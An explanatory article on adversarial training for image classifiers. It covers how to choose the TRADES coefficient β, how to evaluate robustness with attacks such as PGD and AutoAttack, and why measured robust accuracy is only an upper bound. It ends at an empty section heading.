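# Choosing the trade-off coefficient in adversarial training and testing whether the robustness is real

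## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and robust accuracy

Adversarial training is meant to keep small, deliberately chosen changes to an image from altering a classifier's answer. It searches for harmful changes while the classifier is learning and trains the classifier on the altered images. This usually reduces accuracy on ordinary images somewhat. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Their network classified 95.2% of unmodified test images correctly after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. *VanillaBench* (2026), a comparison of robust and ordinary classifiers, reports that the gap has narrowed since then but remains substantial, especially on harder datasets.

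*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2019) proposed TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training in which a single coefficient, β, sets how much weight robustness gets relative to ordinary accuracy. Choosing β well requires measuring both. Clean accuracy, which is accuracy on unmodified test images, can be measured in one pass over the test set. Robustness is much harder to measure because it depends on the worst change an attacker could make, and no practical procedure is certain to find that change.

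### Small changes with large effects

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes an adversarial example as an input with a small but intentionally worst-case perturbation that makes a model give a wrong answer with high confidence. In its best-known illustration, reproduced in the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a network labels a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after a change no viewer would notice. Each pixel value changed by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record.

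Their explanation for why such a small change is enough starts from a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose the attacker moves every input by ε in the direction that does harm, which depends on the sign of its weight. With n inputs and an average weight of size m, the sum shifts by ε·m·n. The effect on the output therefore grows with the number of inputs, even though each one changes by only ε. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so 3,072 small changes add up. The effects of random noise of the same size mostly cancel out, so noise is a poor substitute for an attack in both training and testing. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits with random noise added to each pixel, it still misclassified at least 86.2% of their adversarial examples.

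### The threat model

A claim of robustness means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows. For images, the usual threat model lets the attacker add a perturbation δ whose size in a stated norm is at most a budget ε. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, set the budgets for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm and 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

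On a scale from 0 to 255, the ℓ∞ budget lets each colour value change by up to 8 levels, so a red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that the altered image must stay within the valid range, so a value of 250 can rise only to 255. All 3,072 values may change at once. If each changes by the full 8 levels, the perturbation has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74 on a 0-to-1 scale, more than three times the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. But that ℓ2 budget lets an attacker change a single value by half the whole range, which the ℓ∞ budget does not allow. Neither set of perturbations contains the other, so a robustness figure for one norm cannot be used as a figure for the other.

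The budget has to be small enough that the correct label stays correct. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who may change every pixel by more than half the range can turn any image into a uniform grey, which no classifier could label correctly. Croce and colleagues call robustness within sensible budgets necessary but not sufficient, since real images also vary in ways that no small norm bound captures, such as rotation or a shift in colour.

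What the attacker knows matters just as much. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the complete model, including its weights, and can compute gradients through it. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks that access and must either query the model and observe its outputs or craft examples on a substitute model and hope that they also fool the target. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues kept 50.0% accuracy against a seven-step white-box attack. Accuracy was 64.2% when the same attack used gradients from an independently trained copy, and 86.0% when it used gradients from a copy trained only on ordinary images. Clean accuracy was 87.3%, so a test with only this last kind of transferred example would have made the network look almost fully robust.

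### Cross-entropy and KL divergence

Attacks and training both need a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, such as cross-entropy. A classifier produces one score per class and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct class. It is about 0.11 when that probability is 0.9, about 0.69 at 0.5 and about 4.6 at 0.01, so it is largest for confident mistakes.

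Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two sets of probabilities and doesn't need the correct label. For probabilities p and q, it is the sum of p·log(p/q) over all classes. It is zero when the two sets agree and grows as they move apart. If a model gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 on the original image and 0.6 and 0.4 on the perturbed one, the divergence is about 0.23. Swapping p and q gives about 0.31, so the order matters. The usual implementation of TRADES applies KL divergence to the model's predictions on an image and on its perturbed version.

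### FGSM and PGD

The gradient of the loss with respect to the image shows, for every pixel value, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues uses only the sign of this gradient and takes one step of the full permitted size:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its label, θ the network's weights and L the loss. The attack requires one gradient computation. It is exact for logistic regression, a linear classifier, but a deep network's loss is nonlinear within the perturbation budget, so the best direction at the original image may not be the best farther from it.

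Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with the bending by taking several smaller steps and recomputing the gradient after each one. (The attack climbs the loss, so "ascent" would be the more accurate name.) Under an ℓ∞ budget it runs as follows:

1. Add to every pixel value a random amount between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image and keep its sign.
3. Move every value by a step size α in the direction of that sign.
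4. Project back into the permitted set: return any value that lies more than ε from the original to the nearest limit, and clip it to the valid range.
5. Repeat from the second step for a fixed number of rounds.

If the red value is again 120, with a budget of 8 levels and a step size of 2, a random start might put it at 125. If the gradient is positive twice in a row, the value rises to 127 and then to 129, and the projection returns it to 128. If the gradient then turns negative, the value drops to 126. The attacker can also restart the procedure from other random points and keep the most damaging result.

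PGD-10 means ten such steps. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained with ten steps of 2/255. Zhang and colleagues trained with ten steps of 0.007 under a budget of 0.031, slightly below 8/255, and tested with 20 and 1,000 steps of 0.003. But the number of steps is a poor measure of an attack's strength. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that with a fixed step size the loss tends to level off after a few iterations, often at a lower value than a search with a better step-size schedule reaches.

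### Training as a min-max problem

Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks to minimize an equal mixture of the loss on clean images and the loss on FGSM examples. The equal weighting was their first guess, and it worked well enough that they did not try other values. The error rate on FGSM examples of handwritten digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

Mądry and colleagues gave adversarial training the form that most later work uses. Let Δ be the set of perturbations that the threat model permits. The aim is to find the weights that solve

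min over θ of E[ max over δ ∈ Δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where E is the average over images and their labels. The inner maximization is the attacker's task, to find the perturbation of a given image with the highest loss. The outer minimization is the trainer's task, to adjust the weights so that even this highest loss is small. In practice each training step runs PGD on a batch of images and then updates the weights on the results as if they were ordinary training images. The repeated gradient computations make the procedure slow, typically more than ten times slower than ordinary training by the estimate of Zhang and colleagues.

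A small enough value of the objective would guarantee that no permitted perturbation works only if training solved the inner problem exactly. Training cannot do this, because the loss of a deep network as a function of the perturbation has many separate peaks, and gradient ascent may stop at a low one. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The peaks they found were far apart but very similar in height, with no outliers. They therefore conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD.

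That evidence concerns a few images and the networks the team itself trained, and it does not carry over to every defence. Croce and Hein tested more than 50 published models and found cases where PGD failed badly, which they traced to the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, gives another reason to expect such failures. A network has so many weights that training them is usually easier than theory would suggest, but the search for a perturbation lacks this advantage because a perturbation has only as many adjustable numbers as the image has pixel values.

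Even a perfect search for the highest loss can miss an adversarial example, because PGD maximizes cross-entropy, while the attacker wants a wrong answer. With ten classes, a perturbation that leaves the correct class at a probability of 0.30 and spreads the rest evenly has a cross-entropy of 1.20, yet the answer is still right. Another that leaves the correct class at 0.45 and gives 0.55 to a single rival has a lower cross-entropy, 0.80, but makes the answer wrong. The search would select the first, harmless perturbation. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, argue that replacing the actual error with a convenient loss voids any guarantee about the trained classifier's robustness.

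### Why measured robust accuracy is an upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly under every perturbation in Δ. Croce and colleagues note that computing it exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, which makes it impractical for large models. Testers therefore run an attack and count the images the model still classifies correctly. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, because an image that withstands every perturbation in Δ also withstands the ones the attack tries. The measured figure can be far above the true one, because an attack can fail to find a successful perturbation that exists.

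The bound tightened as the attack improved on the network of Mądry and colleagues. The same network had an accuracy of 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Croce and Hein found a much more extreme case in a 2020 CIFAR-10 defence with a published robust accuracy of 31.4%. An improved version of PGD left 89.48% of the test images correctly classified when it maximized cross-entropy, but none when it used a different loss. Testing with cross-entropy alone would have made the defence look like one of the most robust in existence.

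Robustness overestimation occurs when the measured robust accuracy is higher than the accuracy under a stronger attack within the same threat model. To guard against it, evaluators usually run several different kinds of attack and count an image as misclassified if any of them succeeds. Adding an attack can lower the resulting upper bound on robust accuracy but cannot raise it. AutoAttack, the standard test of this kind, is a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning for each model.

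A certified guarantee is a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the model's answer on a given image. The share of correctly classified images with such a proof is a lower bound on robust accuracy, while attacks give an upper bound. The two bounds are sometimes close. For one network that classifies handwritten digits, Croce and Hein report a verified lower bound of 93.32%, and AutoAttack gives an upper bound of 93.96%, so the true value lies between them. For most models the certified figure is far too low to be informative, so Croce and colleagues publish only upper bounds.

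### Datasets, models and data splits

Most of the experiments on β use CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten classes. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images in 100 classes, so each class has 500 training images instead of 5,000. The models are mostly residual networks, in which shortcut connections add the input of a block of layers to its output. ResNet-18 has 18 layers and needs little enough compute to train many times. A WideResNet has more channels in each layer, and its name gives the depth and the widening factor, so WRN-34-10 has 34 layers and is ten times as wide as the basic design. Network size matters more in adversarial training than in ordinary training. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against PGD could collapse into predicting the same class for every image, although they learned well from unmodified images.

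The trainer uses training images to set the network's weights, and held-out validation images to compare coefficients and decide which saved version of the network (a checkpoint) to keep. Test images should be used only once, at the end, because a choice made on the test set leaks information about it into the result. Holding images back need not lower robust accuracy much. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 of the CIFAR-10 training images and used them to pick a checkpoint of a ResNet-18, which reached a robust accuracy of 53.1% on the test set under PGD. The best checkpoint on the test set itself reached 53.3%.

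Robustness experiments similarly need separate attacks for selection and final testing. The selection attack is used to compare settings or checkpoints on the validation images, and it is often a short PGD run because it has to run many times. If the final test repeats this attack on fresh images, it can reveal that the chosen setting or checkpoint was overfitted to the validation images, but not that it scored well because of a weakness in the attack.

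## What the TRADES coefficient weighs

A classifier can fail under attack either because it already misclassifies the unmodified image, or because it classifies that image correctly but places it so close to a decision boundary that a permitted perturbation pushes it across. TRADES penalizes both failures, and β sets how heavily it penalizes a prediction that changes under attack relative to an error on an unmodified image. The theory behind the method justifies including both penalties in the loss but does not determine β.

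### Natural error and boundary error

Zhang and colleagues develop the theory for two classes, labelled −1 and +1. The network gives each input x a single score f(x), and the sign of the score is its prediction, so the answer is right when f(x)·y is positive. The decision boundary is the set of inputs with a score of zero. Three error rates follow:

- The natural error R_nat is the probability that f(X)·Y ≤ 0. It equals one minus clean accuracy.
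- The robust error R_rob is the probability that some X′ within ε of X has f(X′)·Y ≤ 0. It equals one minus robust accuracy.
- The boundary error R_bdy is the probability that the model classifies X correctly although X lies within ε of the decision boundary.

These satisfy an exact identity:

R_rob = R_nat + R_bdy

Robust error is the sum of natural error, the share of images misclassified without an attack, and boundary error, the share classified correctly but close enough to the decision boundary for an attacker to push them across it. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues had 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% accuracy under twenty steps of PGD, so its natural error was 12.7% and its boundary error was at least 41.5%.

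Zhang and colleagues show with a small example that natural error and boundary error can conflict. Inputs are spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, which is divided into stripes of width ε with alternating correct labels. The Bayes classifier, which predicts the more probable label at every point, follows the stripes exactly, so its natural error is 0. But every point lies within ε of a neighbouring stripe, so its boundary error and robust error are both 1. A classifier that always answers +1 is wrong on half of the inputs, but it has no decision boundary for a perturbation to cross, so its natural and robust errors are both 1/2.

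If we weight the boundary error by w, the objective to minimize becomes R_nat + w·R_bdy. The Bayes classifier gives a value of w and the constant classifier gives 1/2, so the constant classifier is better when w exceeds 1/2. When w = 1, the objective equals the robust error, and a smaller weight favours ordinary accuracy.

The example proves that a conflict is possible, but it doesn't show how large the conflict is for photographs. In the example, the correct label changes within the perturbation budget, which a sensible threat model for images rules out.

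### A bound that holds for every λ

Gradient descent cannot minimize these error rates directly, because each image counts as 0 or 1 and a small change in the weights usually doesn't change the count. Zhang and colleagues replace the count with a surrogate loss φ, a function that falls gradually as f(x)·y rises. They require φ to be classification-calibrated, which means that wherever one label is more probable than the other, any score with the wrong sign has a strictly higher expected loss than the best score. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − f(x)·y), and the logistic loss both meet this condition.

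Their Theorem 3.1 then bounds the robust error:

R_rob(f) − R*_nat ≤ ψ⁻¹( R_φ(f) − R*_φ ) + E[ max over X′ of φ( f(X′)·f(X) / λ ) ]

Here R*_nat is the lowest natural error that any classifier can reach. R_φ(f) is the average surrogate loss on unmodified inputs, and R*_φ is its lowest possible value. The function ψ⁻¹ depends only on φ and turns excess loss into a limit on excess natural error; for the hinge loss, it is the identity. The robust error exceeds the best possible natural error by at most the sum of two terms, one for performance on unmodified inputs and one for how far the score can move within the budget.

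The proof uses the identity above to split the robust error, then uses calibration to bound the natural part. For the boundary part, it drops the condition that the model classifies X correctly, which can only increase the probability. This leaves the probability that some permitted X′ gets a different prediction from X. In that case f(X′)·f(X) is zero or negative, and it stays so when divided by a positive λ. Since the theorem requires φ to be at least 1 at zero, every such case adds at least 1 to the average.

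This last step works for any λ above 0, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer one value over another. With the hinge loss, suppose the attack can lower the product f(X′)·f(X) to −0.5, which reverses the prediction. The penalty is then 1.25 for λ = 2, 1.5 for λ = 1 and 3 for λ = 0.25, all above 1. If the attack can only lower the product to 0.5, the prediction stays the same and the penalties are 0.75, 0.5 and 0. Changing λ changes the penalty in both cases, but the bound still holds.

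The bound is tight for surrogate losses that fall to zero as the margin grows (Theorem 3.2). For any given gap between the robust error and the best natural error, there are a distribution, a classifier and a λ for which the two sides of the inequality are almost equal. But these cases are constructed, so the theorem does not identify a good λ for a given set of images.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the two sides of the bound on a real task, telling the handwritten digits 1 and 3 apart. For λ of 2, 3, 4 and 5, the sides differed by 0.0059 to 0.0068, with no steady trend as λ increased. They call these differences very small, but the robust error was only 0.0057 to 0.0066, so the bound was about twice the robust error.

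The training loss also departs from the theorem by leaving out ψ⁻¹. According to a footnote, this is for simplicity, and λ approximately accounts for the effect of the missing function, the trade-off between natural and boundary error, and how well the surrogate fits the boundary error it replaces. A good λ therefore depends on the surrogate and the data as well as on how much the trainer values robustness.

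### From two classes to many

For two classes, the theorem suggests minimizing

E[ φ( f(X)·Y ) + max over X′ of φ( f(X)·f(X′) / λ ) ]

An image classifier with ten classes has ten scores, so there is no single product to take. Zhang and colleagues replace φ with a multi-class loss L, such as cross-entropy, and move λ outside it:

E[ L( f(X), Y ) + max over X′ of L( f(X), f(X′) ) / λ ]

Moving λ outside the surrogate loss changes its effect. In the two-class loss, λ rescales the product before the surrogate is applied, while in the multi-class loss it rescales the penalty itself. For example, with the hinge loss, a product of 0.5 and λ = 0.25, the penalty is 0 if λ is inside the surrogate and 2 if it is outside. A value of λ that works for the two-class loss therefore may not work for the multi-class one.

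In the form that most users train with, the second term is the KL divergence. *SORA* (2026), a paper on faster adversarial training, writes the loss for one image as

CE( f(x), y ) + β · max over x′ of KL( f(x) ‖ f(x′) ), with β = 1/λ

where CE is cross-entropy and f(x) now stands for the model's class probabilities. The cross-entropy between two sets of probabilities equals their KL divergence plus the entropy of the first set, which measures how spread out it is. That entropy does not depend on x′, so the worst perturbation is the same either way. But cross-entropy in the second term would also add β times the entropy of the clean prediction to the loss and so reward confidence. The KL term is zero whenever the two predictions agree, however uncertain they are.

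### The training algorithm

One round of TRADES training processes a batch of images as follows:

1. Copy each image and add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to every value.
2. Run PGD on the copy for a fixed number of steps, to increase the divergence between the predictions on the original and on the copy.
3. Average cross-entropy on the originals plus β times the divergence over the batch, and update the network's weights to reduce it.

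Without the noise in the first step, the search would never start. The divergence between a prediction and itself is zero, its minimum, so its gradient at the original image is also zero and gives no direction. An attack on cross-entropy with the true label does not have this problem, since that loss usually has a nonzero gradient at the original image. The noise can be tiny, with a standard deviation of about a quarter of one level on a scale of 0 to 255, while the budget of 0.031 allows almost 8 levels.

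β plays no part in the search for a perturbation, because multiplying the divergence by a positive number leaves the gradient's sign unchanged. It enters only at the weight update. There the network can reduce the divergence in two ways: it can bring the attacked prediction closer to the clean one, or it can make the clean prediction less confident and so closer to the attacked one. Less confident predictions help to explain why a large β costs clean accuracy. In the extreme, a network that gives every image the same probabilities has a divergence of zero. In the striped example the TRADES solution likewise approaches the constant classifier as λ goes to 0, and the Bayes classifier as λ grows without limit.

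### A worked example

Take one image and a choice between two classes. Model A gives the true class a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.6 under attack. Model B gives it 0.8 and 0.7. Their cross-entropies on the clean image are 0.105 and 0.223, and their KL terms are 0.226 and 0.026. Model A has the lower TRADES loss when β is small. Model B overtakes it when

β > (0.223 − 0.105) / (0.226 − 0.026) ≈ 0.59

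Both models classify the image correctly with and without the attack, so their clean and robust accuracy on it are identical. The coefficient ranks them by their predicted probabilities, which accuracy does not measure.

Model C gives the true class 0.6 in both cases. Its cross-entropy is 0.511 and its KL term is zero.

| β | Loss of A (0.9 → 0.6) | Loss of B (0.8 → 0.7) | Loss of C (0.6 → 0.6) |
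|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.105 | 0.223 | 0.511 |
| 0.5 | 0.219 | 0.236 | 0.511 |
| 1 | 0.332 | 0.249 | 0.511 |
| 6 | 1.463 | 0.378 | 0.511 |
| 12 | 2.821 | 0.532 | 0.511 |

Once β exceeds about 11.2, C has a lower loss than B, although B gives the true class a higher probability both on the clean image and under attack. A very large β therefore favors predictions that stay the same under attack, even if they are worse on both the clean and the attacked image.

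### PGD training and logit pairing

The loss in Mądry and colleagues' PGD adversarial training has only one term, the cross-entropy between the prediction on the attacked input and the true label, so there is no coefficient to set. In the example, A and C both have a loss of 0.511 and B has a loss of 0.357, so B ranks first. This loss is also an upper bound on the robust error, but Zhang and colleagues object that the bound may be loose in complex problems and may not capture the trade-off with clean accuracy.

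PGD training and TRADES differ most on images that the model already gets wrong. Suppose a model predicts the same class probabilities with and without the attack, and gives the true class only 0.2. PGD training pushes the attacked prediction towards the label. In TRADES the KL term is zero, so only the cross-entropy on the clean image corrects the mistake. The KL term doesn't use the label because the label drops out of the boundary term in the proof of Theorem 3.1. Zhang and colleagues point out that a trainer can therefore compute the term on unlabelled images too, and so estimate it from more data.

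Adversarial logit pairing looks similar to TRADES because it also penalizes the distance between the clean and attacked outputs. Its loss combines cross-entropy on clean and attacked images with the Euclidean distance between their logits, the scores before conversion to probabilities. It finds perturbations by attacking the true label, whereas TRADES attacks the model's own prediction on the clean image.

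Distance between logits can rank changes differently from KL divergence. If an attack lowers the true class from 0.999 to 0.99 in a two-class problem, the gap between the two logits shrinks by 2.31. If it lowers the true class from 0.6 to 0.4, the gap changes by 0.81, although the answer is now wrong. The KL divergences are 0.007 and 0.081, so KL penalizes the harmful change about twelve times as much. Zhang and colleagues note that logit pairing lacks a theoretical guarantee. It can also leave a model with gradients that mislead an attack even though adversarial examples still exist.

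### Does the practical loss keep the guarantee?

The TRADES guarantee is in doubt when there are more than two classes. Robey and colleagues object that the divergence term makes the TRADES objective non-calibrated, a brief remark that Robey repeats in his thesis. If they are right, a network could reach the lowest possible TRADES loss without having the lowest possible robust error.

A calculation supports the objection. The proof of Theorem 3.1 requires a penalty of at least 1 whenever an attack changes the prediction. If the probability of the true class falls from 0.51 to 0.49, the prediction changes, but the KL divergence is only 0.0008. β would have to be about 1,250 to raise that penalty to 1. When Model A's probability for the true class falls from 0.9 to 0.6, its answer stays correct, but the penalty is almost 300 times as large. The KL term therefore does not bound the boundary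 error at ordinary values of β.

The calibration of cross-entropy does not solve the problem either. For the multi-class step, Zhang and colleagues rely on *Multiclass Classification Calibration Functions* (2016), in which a surrogate is calibrated if driving its excess to zero also drives the excess classification error to zero. This result covers the first term of TRADES, which compares a prediction with a label, but does not automatically extend to the second, which compares two predictions. *THAT* (2021), which proposes a different form of adversarial training, likewise argues that the tightness result is specific to two classes and that the approximation becomes extremely poor with as many classes as in ImageNet, a collection of photographs usually sorted into 1,000 classes.

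Most of the alternatives have the same weakness, however. *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (2021) concludes that many common surrogates have no guarantee for robust error. It obtains positive results only for particular families of losses under realizability assumptions, which roughly means that some available classifier makes no errors under the threat model. Robey and colleagues report that *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification* (2020) claims that no convex surrogate, such as the hinge or logistic loss, is calibrated for robust error when the classifier is linear, and that the 2021 paper disputes this. Ordinary PGD training is no safer, since it is the main target of Robey and colleagues' criticism.

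A loss of similar shape can have a multi-class guarantee. *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions* (2023) adds to the clean loss a coefficient ν times the largest change in the differences between the true class's score and the others. Its derivation requires ν to be at least √(n − 1)/ρ, where n is the number of classes and ρ is a margin parameter. With ρ = 1, the minimum ν is 3 for ten classes and almost 10 for 100. The paper reports better results than TRADES, but its experiments set both ν and ρ to 1 by default, which makes ν too small for the guarantee. It suggests that cross-validation could find better values.

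Experiments give some idea of how much the missing guarantee matters in practice. Robey and colleagues designed a training method, BETA-AT, to avoid the problem. For each wrong class, it searches for the perturbation that raises that class's score furthest above the true one, then trains on the most damaging of these perturbations. They compared it with TRADES on a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, using a validation set to select each checkpoint. Under an improved version of PGD, TRADES had 43.3% accuracy and BETA-AT with twenty steps had 45.3%. Their clean accuracies were 81.6% and 82.1%. At the last checkpoint, the robust accuracy of TRADES was lower, at 41.3%, while that of BETA-AT was still 45.3%. BETA-AT used twice as many attack steps in training and computed a separate perturbation for each wrong class, so its better objective may not account for the whole difference. The objection removes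 the proof that TRADES works for many classes, and β still has to be chosen by measurement, but these results do not suggest that the method fails in practice.

### Why a value of β does not carry over

The simplest reason for caution is that notation varies between papers. Robey and colleagues report training TRADES with "λ = 5", which would mean β = 0.2 in the notation of Zhang and colleagues. Their clean accuracy of 81.6% suggests β = 5 instead, since Zhang and colleagues measured 81.7% for a ResNet-18 at β = 5 and 89.6% at β = 0.2. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), λ divides the weight between labelled and unlabelled images, and a separate β multiplies the divergence.

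That paper also reverses the divergence, taking KL from the attacked prediction to the clean one. Zhang and colleagues allow either order, but the order changes the effect of a given β. In the worked example, reversing it raises model A's term from 0.226 to 0.311 and model B's from 0.026 to 0.028, so B overtakes A at β ≈ 0.42 instead of 0.59. Averaging the divergence over ten classes instead of summing it makes the term ten times smaller, so β = 6 has the effect of β = 0.6.

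A larger perturbation budget makes the divergence larger. For example, if a linear two-class model gives the true class a probability of 0.9 and the attack shifts the gap between the two scores by 0.5, the KL divergence is 0.013. Doubling the budget doubles the shift and raises the divergence to 0.059, more than four times as much. The same β therefore sets a different balance at the start, though training will change the model in response.

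The effect of β depends on the dataset's difficulty and number of classes. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, raising β from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by a quarter of a percentage point on handwritten digits and by almost ten points on CIFAR-10. When there are many classes, according to *THAT*, the unlikely ones dominate the divergence because it is summed over all classes, so β may mostly weight changes that don't affect the answer.

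Even with the loss, budget and dataset fixed, the network's architecture affects the result. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Architecture Selection via the Trade-off Between Accuracy and Robustness*, minimized weighted sums of clean and adversarial loss, varying the weight to trace a trade-off curve for each architecture. The curves differed with the number of layers and neurons and with the type of network. Each weight corresponds to a slope on the curve. For TRADES, β = 6 means that reducing the divergence by 1 lowers the total loss if it adds less than 6 to the clean loss. Two networks can reach the same slope at very different levels of clean and robust accuracy.

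## Choosing the coefficient for a given task

Because a good value of β does not carry over from one setup to another, the trainer has to find it by experiment. The procedure has eight steps:

1. Fix the threat model.
2. State the requirement as a floor on clean accuracy, a floor on robust accuracy, or a cost for each kind of error.
3. Hold out validation images from the training set and leave the test images alone.
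4. Train models over a spaced grid of β, with several random seeds for each value.
5. Measure clean accuracy and robust accuracy on the validation images, using a selection attack stronger than the training attack.
6. Draw the trade-off curve.
7. Choose the β that best meets the requirement.
8. Test the chosen model once on the unused test images.

The trainer sets the requirement before training begins, because a trainer who has already seen the results can easily choose one that a favourite model meets.

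### Stating the requirement

A floor on clean accuracy suits a task with an outside constraint. If a product is useless below 85% clean accuracy, the trainer picks the most robust model that reaches at least 85%. Published results can help the trainer set a realistic floor. At the 8/255 budget, the robust CIFAR-10 models in *VanillaBench* have clean accuracies of 82% to 94% and AutoAttack accuracies of 27% to 64%, though the model with the highest clean accuracy is not necessarily the most robust. A realistic floor also depends on the threat model. Under the ℓ2 budget of 0.5, one WRN-70-16 in the same comparison reaches 95.51% clean and 87.28% robust accuracy.

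Costs suit a task in which both kinds of error matter and neither has a natural limit. Let p be the share of inputs that an attacker perturbs, c₀ the cost of an error on an ordinary input and c₁ the cost of an error under attack. The expected cost per input is

(1 − p)·c₀·(1 − clean accuracy) + p·c₁·(1 − robust accuracy)

Suppose first that the two costs are equal, and that a larger β lowers clean accuracy by a points and raises robust accuracy by r points. The larger β pays when

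p > a / (a + r)

If an error under attack and an ordinary error are not equally harmful, the trainer replaces p in this test with p·c₁ / (p·c₁ + (1 − p)·c₀), where c₁ is the harm from an error under attack and c₀ is the harm from an ordinary one. For example, if attackers perturb 5% of inputs and an error under attack is twenty times as harmful as an ordinary one, the adjusted value is about 0.51.

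The calculation assumes that attackers choose their inputs at random and find a successful perturbation whenever one exists. It also relies on the measured robust accuracy, so if that measurement overstates robustness, the formula underestimates the cost.

The same test shows whether adversarial training is worthwhile at all. Zhang and colleagues report 95.29% clean accuracy for a WRN-34-10 after ordinary training. With TRADES at β = 1, the same architecture had 88.64% clean accuracy and 49.14% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack. If the ordinary network has zero accuracy under this attack, the threshold is 6.65 / (6.65 + 49.14), or about 0.12. If errors on clean and perturbed inputs are equally harmful, ordinary training is the better choice when attackers perturb fewer than about 12% of inputs.

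### The 2019 sweep on CIFAR-10

In the first published sweep of β, Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at ten values and tested each model with PGD-20. Their results illustrate the method but should not guide the choice of β today, because newer recipes reach much higher accuracy. The last column shows the result of the equal-cost test for each increase in β from the previous row.

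| β | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under PGD-20 (%) | The step up pays if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.01 | 44.68 | – |
| 2 | 85.22 | 48.22 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 83.82 | 49.67 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 82.90 | 50.25 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 81.72 | 50.64 | 0.75 |

Raising β from 1 to 2 lowers clean accuracy by 1.79 points and raises robust accuracy by 3.54. Raising it from 4 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by 1.18 points and raises robust accuracy by only 0.39. Nobody knows p exactly, but a rough range is often enough to choose β. Among these five values, β = 2 is the best choice for any p between 0.34 and 0.49.

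The same table can also be used to choose β when a task sets minimum accuracies. If clean accuracy must be at least 85% and robust accuracy at least 48%, only β = 2 qualifies. If the robust minimum rises to 50%, no row qualifies, and the trainer has to change something other than β, such as the network. The WRN-34-10 at β = 6 had 84.92% clean accuracy and 56.61% accuracy under PGD-20, which is well above the robust minimum but just below the clean one.

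The trade-off is also different on the wider network. Raising β from 1 to 6 on the WRN-34-10 lowered clean accuracy by 3.72 points and raised robust accuracy by 7.47, so the change is worthwhile when p is above 0.33. On the ResNet-18, raising β from 1 to 5 is worthwhile only when p is above 0.47. Sweeping β on a small network to save time may therefore lead to too small a value for the large one.

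It is better to compare all the candidates at once than to move up the grid one step at a time, because the thresholds can go up and down. In the ResNet-18 results below β = 1, the threshold is 0.30 for the step from 0.2 to 0.4, then 0.18, 0.33 and 0.16 for the steps up to 1. With p = 0.28, a trainer who stops at the first step that does not raise expected accuracy stays at β = 0.2, where expected accuracy is 75.04%, compared with 75.16% at β = 1. The difference is tiny, but a noisier sweep could produce a larger one.

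On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, improving robustness reduced clean accuracy much less. Zhang and colleagues used a small convolutional network and a budget of 0.1. Raising β from 0.1 to 5 increased robust accuracy from 91.09% to 95.65% and lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point, so the higher β is the better choice once p exceeds about 0.05. Raising β from 4 to 5 changed neither figure. They suggest that clean accuracy hardly fell because the task is easier.

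Many papers summarize the trade-off with a single score, and each score implies a choice of p. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026), a benchmark of adversarial training methods, averages clean and AutoAttack accuracy, which amounts to p = 0.5 with equal costs. On the 2019 sweep, the average of clean and robust accuracy is highest at β = 3, 0.025 points above β = 2. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) reports a score called NRR, whose values match the harmonic mean of clean and robust accuracy. The harmonic mean gives more weight to the lower figure and would select β = 4 on the same sweep. With either score, one still needs to estimate how often attacks occur and what the errors cost.

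### Where the default of 6 comes from

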